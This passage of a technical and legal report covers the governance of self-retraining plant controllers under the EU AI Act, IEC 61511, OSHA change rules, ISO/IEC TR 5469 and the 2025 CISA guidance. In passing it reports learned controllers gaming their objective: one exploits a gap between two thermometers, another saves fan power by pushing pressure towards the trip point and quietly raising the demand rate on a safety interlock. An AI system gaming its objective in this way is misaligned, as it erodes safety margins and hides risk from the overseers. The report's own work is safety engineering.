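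If the supplier did not plan for retraining, an owner whose retraining substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the AI Act and takes on all the provider's duties. The original supplier must then share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the owner access for testing. For ordinary machinery, the owner becomes the manufacturer only if the retraining meets the much stricter conditions of the Machinery Regulation.

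Most optimisers are not high-risk, and retraining them rarely calls for a new guard. In those cases neither law gives the owner a supplier's duties, even though the supplier never tested the retrained version. The contract therefore has to state who is responsible for that version. The simplest rule is that whoever starts the retraining is responsible for testing the result.

An owner can also change the controller's legal status without retraining it. Suppose the policy has kept pressure well below its limit for a year, and the owner disconnects a pressure interlock that keeps causing nuisance trips. The plant now relies on the policy to prevent dangerous pressure. Its failure would endanger people, so the AI Act may treat it as a safety component and the owner as its provider. The contract should prohibit removing an interlock on the grounds that the learned policy has performed well.

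## Plant safety standards and the 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

When an optimiser runs above working interlocks, EU law leaves most of its governance contract to the plant's owner. Process plants have long had standards for how reliable an interlock must be and procedures for approving changes. The owner can borrow from these, but they were written for controllers that stay the same between approvals.

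### How plants put a number on an interlock

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 applies it to process industries such as chemicals, oil refining and paper. India adopted the first edition of IEC 61511 unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009). In IEC 61511, a safety instrumented function links a sensor, a logic unit and a device that acts. On the example plant, a pressure sensor, a small logic unit and a relay could stop a compressor when refrigerant pressure gets too high. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act.

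The standard sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), according to how often they may fail.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are frequent or continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
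| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants because it is hard to maintain. Designers who find they need it should first consider making the process itself safer.

An interlock that seldom acts can break without anyone noticing, since a stuck relay looks like a working one until the pressure rises. Technicians therefore run proof tests to find and repair hidden faults. If hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ and the tests are T years apart, a fault stays hidden for T/2 on average, and the probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. With one hidden fault per century and a test every year, this probability is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, which is SIL 2. With a test every four years, it is 0.02, which is only SIL 1.

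This arithmetic works for parts that fail at random, but not for mistakes in specification, design or software, which IEC 61511 treats as systematic failures. A bad policy is a systematic failure because it will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions return. A proof test also applies only to the version tested, so a safety function that retrained nightly would need a new test every day.

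### Separation from ordinary control

The PID loops, the building management system and any learned optimiser above them are ordinary control systems. IEC 61511 requires them to be separate enough from the interlocks that their faults cannot stop the interlocks from working, unless the owner builds them to that standard. The control systems and the interlocks may exchange readings. Before they share a sensor or valve whose failure could both create a need for the interlocks and stop them from responding, engineers have to show that the overall risk is acceptable.

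Sharing a sensor between the controller and the safety interlock is riskier when the controller learns. Trane's controller learned to save energy by using a difference between two thermometers' readings. If a shared pressure sensor reads low, a learning controller could push the true pressure up without the interlock detecting anything unusual.

The standard also bars engineers from assuming that ordinary control causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says this is probably the most argued-over sentence in IEC 61511, and notes that a controller with a better claimed rate becomes a SIL 1 safety function. When ordinary control serves as a layer of protection, engineers may credit it only with a risk reduction factor of less than 10.

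Engineers may not assume a rate better than the 11-year figure, and a new controller could be much worse. It takes 30 years without a demand to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a controller causes fewer than 0.1 demands a year. A policy that changes every night cannot build up such a record, though a plant's old rules might have one.

### When an adaptive controller raises the demand rate

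Suppose the example plant's safety team expects refrigerant pressure to reach the interlock's trip point 0.1 times a year, and the interlock fails on one demand in 200. The dangerous event then happens 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years, a rate the owner accepts.

The adaptive controller then learns to save fan power by running the condenser warmer, which brings the pressure closer to the trip point. Demands on the interlock rise to one a year. The interlock is just as reliable as before, but the dangerous event now happens 1 × 0.005 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. Every proof test still succeeds and the energy bill falls, so nothing prompts anyone to recalculate the risk.

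| Arrangement | Demands on the interlock per year | Interlock's failure probability | Dangerous event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules | 0.1 | 0.005 | once in 2,000 years |
| Adaptive controller, same interlock | 1 | 0.005 | once in 200 years |
| Adaptive controller, better interlock | 1 | 0.0005 | once in 2,000 years |
| Adaptive controller, same interlock, independent earlier trip | 0.125 | 0.005 | once in 1,600 years |

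The better interlock in the third row has to reach SIL 3. By the formula above, testing it every five weeks instead of every year would be enough, but SIL 3 usually also needs duplicate sensors and valves.

In the last row, a trip hands control to the fallback controller before the pressure reaches the interlock, and engineers credit it with reducing risk by a factor of 8. This repair is cheaper, and it gives the kill switch a measurable safety value. The credit is justified only if the trip works independently of the learner and has its own pressure sensor.

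The interlock in the example is at the boundary between low-demand and high-demand operation. According to Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* (2017), a function with more than one demand a year counts as high-demand. Engineers then judge it by dangerous failures per hour. One hidden fault per century is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. A slight further rise in demands would therefore move the interlock from SIL 2 to SIL 1 with no change to its parts.

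IEC 61511 already requires plants to compare actual demand rates with the assumed ones. An adaptive plant should do so after every demand. At a true rate of 0.1 demands a year, the probability of two or more in a year is only 0.5 per cent, so a second demand within a year should trigger re-certification. A year without demands is weak evidence of a low rate, because even at one demand a year, 37 per cent of years pass without any. The plant should also count how often pressure enters a band just below the trip point, and compare this with the count from a year under the old rules. A plant that leaves its interlocks active, as ENEOS Materials did, still needs this check.

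### Whether a nightly refit is a replacement in kind

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA, governs changes at sites with more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, or with 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more of most flammable gases and liquids in one place. A sizeable butadiene column would probably be covered. Most office chiller plants would not, but their owners can copy the rule's procedure for changes.

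Before changing the process, its equipment or its procedures, the employer has to address five things:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed part of the process starts up.

The rule exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", so swapping a worn pump for one of the same specification needs no review. IEC 61511 has the same exemption for safety systems, which it calls "like for like".

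A nightly refit should count as a change rather than a replacement in kind, although OSHA does not appear to have ruled on learned controllers. OSHA's non-mandatory guidance lists "computer program revisions" as equipment changes. A supplier could argue that if the design specification consists of the inputs, actions, limits and release tests, every version that passes the tests satisfies it. But two policies can pass the same tests and still differ in how often they drive the pressure towards the trip point, whereas two pumps that satisfy the same specification behave alike because it fixes the flow they deliver at each pressure.

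The same guidance makes daily changes more manageable. Operators may vary conditions within established limits and need a written review only to operate outside them. For a minor, well-understood change, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough. The example plant could therefore put its learning procedure and change-control plan through one full review, then use a checklist for each new version. Software would fill in the test scores, the drift from the approved version and the latest count of near-trips.

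At five minutes a day, reviewing these sheets would take about 30 hours a year, but somebody who has signed 200 unremarkable sheets will probably stop reading them. Weekly releases, each with a half-hour review, would take 26 hours a year and leave time to examine what changed. Operators could also receive a short weekly note on the settings that changed most, which is closer to the training OSHA requires than a new version number each day.

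OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that without a time limit they tend to become permanent. The example plant's nightly routine has no time limit either, so if refits keep failing their tests, an old version could stay in control for months in conditions it was never trained on. Each version should expire after, say, 14 days. The fallback would then take over until an engineer has found out why the refits fail.

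### Where the international report on AI permits online learning

TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts uses of AI by how they can affect a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in service |
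| --- | --- | --- |
| A | works inside the safety system | no |
| B | helps engineers develop the safety system | no |
| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | no |
| D | is outside it, with enough separation and control to have no effect on it | possible |

The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The adaptive controller with one demand a year therefore belongs in level C, where the classification allows only offline learning. An owner who wants level D has to show that the controller does not affect the interlocks, and separate wiring alone is not enough evidence. A contract can require the plant to freeze the policy if demands exceed the assumed rate, and to keep it frozen until engineers have recalculated the risk.

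A second scale classifies the AI technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop under existing safety standards. Class II AI does not fully meet those standards, but additional methods can make up the shortfall. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. Deep learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. There is no accepted way to use class III AI at levels A to C, but engineers can use all three classes at level D.

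According to the report, simple limits on a controller's output are often inadequate because a plant takes time to respond, so pressure may keep rising after the compressor has slowed down. A supervisor has to act while the plant can still be kept safe, which is the purpose of the Simplex margin. Exploration is also a concern when nothing adequately separates the controller's random actions from a dangerous process. The controller in the example plant takes about 5,300 exploratory actions a year, so if only one of them brought the pressure to the trip point, exploration alone would account for the extra demand. The contract should forbid exploration when the pressure is in the band just below that point.

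TR 5469 is informative, as the certification company Nemko Digital points out, so nobody can certify a controller against it. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists a committee draft of the third part, with a comment period that closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of the second part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, the arrangement most adaptive plants need. Until the series is final, a contract can cite TR 5469's usage levels and provide for a review when TS 22440 appears.

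### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice to owners of critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote it with its Australian counterpart and other partners. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment.

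The 2025 guidance is the closest thing to an official checklist for AI in plant control, but it contains no numerical trip thresholds and no procedure for approving a retrained model. The table lists five of its recommendations alongside terms the example plant could adopt.

| Recommendation | What it leaves open | Possible term for the example plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the AI's inputs and outputs | which other fields to keep, and for how long | all 155 numbers per decision, for ten years |
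| Give the AI its own identity in the logs | whether a retrained version needs a new identity | the controller's name and version number on every command |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | the metrics, their values and who may change them | thresholds that together allow about one false trip a year |
| Limit active control without a person in the loop | which actions, and for how long | a person approves chiller starts and stops |
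| Add points for people to intervene where AI updates control logic | how often, and on what evidence | a named engineer releases one version a week |

The learned policy's need for a separate identity is easy to overlook. If the policy sends setpoints through an operator's account, the log records its commands as the operator's, and an investigator cannot tell an override from an ordinary decision. The fallback controller needs its own identity for the same reason.

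The agencies expect that operators can move software thresholds from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as they gain experience. But a detector that keeps learning may come to treat a slow drift as normal, as networks retrained nightly can, so the example plant should also keep its fixed limits on pressure and temperature.

CISA and its partners encourage owners to refine models continuously with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. They also recommend regular audits and clear responsibilities. They do not specify who may accept a new version, what tests it must pass or how much it may differ from the previous one. Their example of monitoring is a predictive-maintenance system that can only read plant data. A bad recommendation from that system might waste a spare part, but a bad version of an adaptive controller acts on the equipment before anyone has read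 a report.

The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's network without leaving a permanent way in. This conflicts with cloud-based control, because a controller in the cloud has to send its commands back into the plant. The example plant can keep the policy on a local computer, push data out for the nightly refit, and bring in each new version through a single controlled release, where the engineer can stop a bad update.

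### A person in the loop at 288 decisions a day

A person in the loop approves an action before the equipment carries it out. If an operator spent two minutes reviewing each of the example plant's 288 daily decisions, the reviews would take 9.6 hours a day, or about 3,500 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs.

Approval is realistic for slower processes and for a limited time, as in the six months of manual entry at Yokkaichi. It is impossible for the 6,000 kg robot, which needs a decision every 50 milliseconds.

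More human involvement can also make a plant less safe. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they do not know about the black ice that made it slow down. An operator might similarly raise a chiller's load without realising that the policy had reduced it because condenser pressure was rising. The control-room screen should show the reason for such a change before it offers an override.

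The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) summarises the recommendation more narrowly, as keeping a person in the loop for critical decisions. This rule is workable if the contract lists those decisions. The list could include releasing a new version, widening a limit and returning to the learned policy after an interlock has acted, which all happen rarely enough for a person to study the evidence. The safety system should also hold the plant in its safe state until a person resets it, as IEC 61511 normally requires, and the learner should have no access to the reset.

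Chiller starts and stops are the only routine commands in the example plant that could wait for approval. Because of the two-hour limit on switching, an operator would get at most 12 requests a day per machine. If nobody answers before the next decision, the machines already running should keep running. The automatic trip must still work while a request is pending.
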